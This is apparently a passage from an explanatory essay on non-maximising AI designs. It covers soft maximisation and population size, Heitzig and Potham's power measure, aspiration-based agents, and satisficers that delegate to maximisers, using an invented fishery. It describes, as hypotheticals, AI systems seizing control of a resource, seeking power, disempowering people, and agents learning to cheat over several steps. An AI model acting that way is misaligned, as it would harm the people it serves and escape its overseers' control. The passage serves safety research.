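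### Soft maximisation and the size of the population

Soft maximisation usually means choosing each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × total),

which physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. The parameter β sets how strongly the system prefers high totals. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches a maximiser. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their totals.

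That causes trouble in a large population. Suppose one action gives everyone 0.01 units more than another, and β is 1.

| People | Difference in the total | Odds in favour of the better-scoring action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | About 22,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | More than 10^4342 to 1 |

The people are no better off per head in the last row than in the first. A designer who tested the system on ten people would see weak preferences, but with the same β the system would behave almost exactly like a maximiser when it ran a city. If the 0.01 came from an error that everyone shared, softness would not protect against it.

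A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because when every total grows in proportion to the population, the ranking stays the same, and so does the top tenth. Designers can fix soft maximisation by using the average instead of the total, or equivalently by dividing β by the number of people. The odds are then 1.01 to 1 in every row.

Soft maximisation of the average can have a bound like the quantilizer's. Suppose the system starts from a trusted distribution P, multiplies each policy's probability by exp(β × average), and then rescales. If averages lie between 0 and 1, no policy becomes more than exp(β) times as likely as under P. With β = 2.3 that factor is about 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If the system used the total for 1,000 people instead, the factor could be as large as exp(2,300).

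Even when properly scaled, soft maximisation doesn't stop a planner from risking a collapse if the risky policy has the higher score. In the invented fishery, intensive fishing scores 0.26 units more per household than cautious fishing. A planner that chooses once between the two policies, with β = 1 and the average score, picks intensive fishing 57 per cent of the time. If it uses the total score for 1,000 households instead, it is practically certain to pick intensive fishing.

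The aggregate of human power, P, that Heitzig and Potham derive from axioms avoids the scale problem without dividing by anything. Each person with I bits of power adds a term 2^(−ξI) to a sum, and P is minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum. If everyone gains d bits, every term, and so the whole sum, shrinks by the factor 2^(−ξd), and P rises by ξd for any number of people. Suppose only the next step matters and the formula's other parameters, including ξ and β, are 1. The odds of the system choosing an action that gives everyone 0.01 bits, over one that changes nothing, are then 2^0.01, or about 1.007 to 1, for ten people or a billion.

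The same property weakens the protection the formula is meant to give individuals. For example, a system acting for 1,000 people with 1 bit of power each might have to choose between two actions, one of which would take away a person's last choice and benefit nobody. A maximiser would never take that action, but a soft maximiser with ξ = 1 takes it almost half the time, because it lowers P by only 0.0014 bits. With ξ = 10 it takes the action about a third of the time, and with ξ = 33 about once in 8.6 million times.

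Designers could raise β instead, but that strengthens every other preference the system has, including the mistaken ones. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of β as a trade-off between actions that disempower people by their measure and actions that only seem to empower them. The arithmetic above suggests that the right β may depend on population size after all, since one person losing a choice changes P less when there are more people.

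### Aiming for a range that the system can reach

Quantilizers and soft maximisers still prefer higher scores, a preference Jobst Heitzig wants to give up. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, he argues that powerful systems should not optimise any objective, because nobody can specify welfare well enough for them to optimise it safely. He proposes giving the system an aspiration instead. The client names a range for the expected total, and the system looks for a policy whose expected total falls anywhere inside that range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers agents with aspirations for several quantities at once.

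The planner needs aspirations for more than one quantity, as the invented fishery shows. Suppose the client asks for an expected catch of between 3.9 and 4.1 units per household over all time. The planner could do this by fishing cautiously in most seasons and less in others. It could also toss a weighted coin at the start, with a 76 per cent chance of fishing intensively forever and a 24 per cent chance of closing the fishery for good. The expected catch is then 0.76 × 5.26 = 4.0 units. Both policies satisfy the request, though the second combines the two most extreme options available. A second aspiration, for the chance that the stock survives 20 seasons, would rule out the coin toss.

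Some readers of Heitzig's post objected that an agent with consistent preferences always maximises something, because a mathematician can construct a function that its behaviour maximises. Heitzig accepts the mathematics but considers it harmless, because someone can write down such a function for any program after the fact, whether or not the program chose its actions by searching for a maximum. He worries about the search, because it finds the extreme policies where a proxy fails.

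Another objection is that a system with a limited goal, such as making a billion paperclips, might eliminate humanity to make its success as likely as possible. Heitzig answers that the client should also specify a probability of success well below 100 per cent. The probability has to be given as a range rather than a minimum, because a plan that is 99.9 per cent certain to succeed also meets a minimum of 90 per cent. Homeostatic planners have a similar problem because they still maximise their score for hitting a target. A planner that is nearly sure every household has 0.6 units can still raise its expected score slightly by measuring again or tightening its control over the fishery.

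Another objection was that the real danger is a highly competent agent whose goals differ from people's, whether or not it optimises. Heitzig agrees that avoiding optimisation isn't enough to make AI safe, and adds that no agent of any kind should acquire too much power. But he thinks avoiding optimisation still matters, because people might survive a system that turns a tenth of the world into paperclips but not one that converts everything.

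### The benefit given up

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the general approach of optimising less strongly as not worth the significant loss of performance it would probably cause. Weaker optimisation restricts everything the system plans and does, whether harmful or not.

Heitzig disputes that a system that stops short must be weak. He says the policy that is best for people is usually not the one that maximises an imperfect proxy. The earlier example of catch and water quality supports his view. Welfare peaked at a catch of 7.1 and was about 4 units lower at the maximum catch of 10. An agent that aimed for a catch between 6 and 8 would have produced at least 4 more units of welfare than the maximiser. If the score had been accurate, stopping there would have given people 2 to 4 fewer units of what they wanted.

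The benefit lost by stopping short of the maximum therefore depends on how good the score is, which designers usually don't know. The loss is smallest where a little optimisation already brings most of the benefit. In the example with 10,000 plans, moving from the managers' own choices to the top tenth raises the estimated catch by 0.18 units and multiplies the worst-case risk by 10. Moving from there to the single best plan adds another 0.21 units but multiplies the worst-case risk by a further 1,000.

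*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system optimises. It describes a training method in which outcomes beyond a short horizon do not directly change the system's behaviour. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined such training with human-style approval of each step and found that the combination could stop language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

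Applied to a shared resource, this method would depend heavily on the approval. A short horizon alone can ruin a fishery, as it did for the simulated manager who considered only each period's profit. The people or models that approve each quota would therefore be solely responsible for considering later seasons. They could do that for a stock they understand, but they might not notice a policy that causes damage slowly.

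### Handing the work to a maximiser

A satisficer is a system that accepts any good-enough result. It may meet its goal by building another system that maximises. Suppose a satisficer has to secure at least 500 units of fish a season. It could plan the fishing itself, or write a program that maximises the catch and give it control of the boats. Both options meet the goal, so the goal gives it no reason to choose one over the other. But a simple maximising program may be easier to write than a careful one, in which case a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option it finds could well choose the maximiser.

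If an aspiration has an upper limit, such as an expected catch of between 4.9 and 5.1 units per household, the system can't meet it by immediately handing the fishery to a maximiser that would get 5.26. But the system could delay the handover until the expected catch fitted the range, or build a program that maximises something the range doesn't cover, such as the number of boats it controls. The designers would need to limit the side effects of the system's actions as well as the results it aims for.

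A quantilizer offers a more general protection. If the managers would hand control to such a program one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. The same hundredfold limit applies to any other way of gaining power, which matters because a system that doesn't maximise may still have an incentive to seek power. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the tendency to seek power extends to decision rules that someone can redirect by changing a parameter such as the goal, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* analyses quantilizers as rules of this type. Heitzig wrote that he had not yet seen a formal argument that non-maximising agents would seek power as readily as maximisers. The quantilizer's bound is a reason to expect they would not, provided the trusted managers rarely seek power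 themselves and the system doesn't choose too often.
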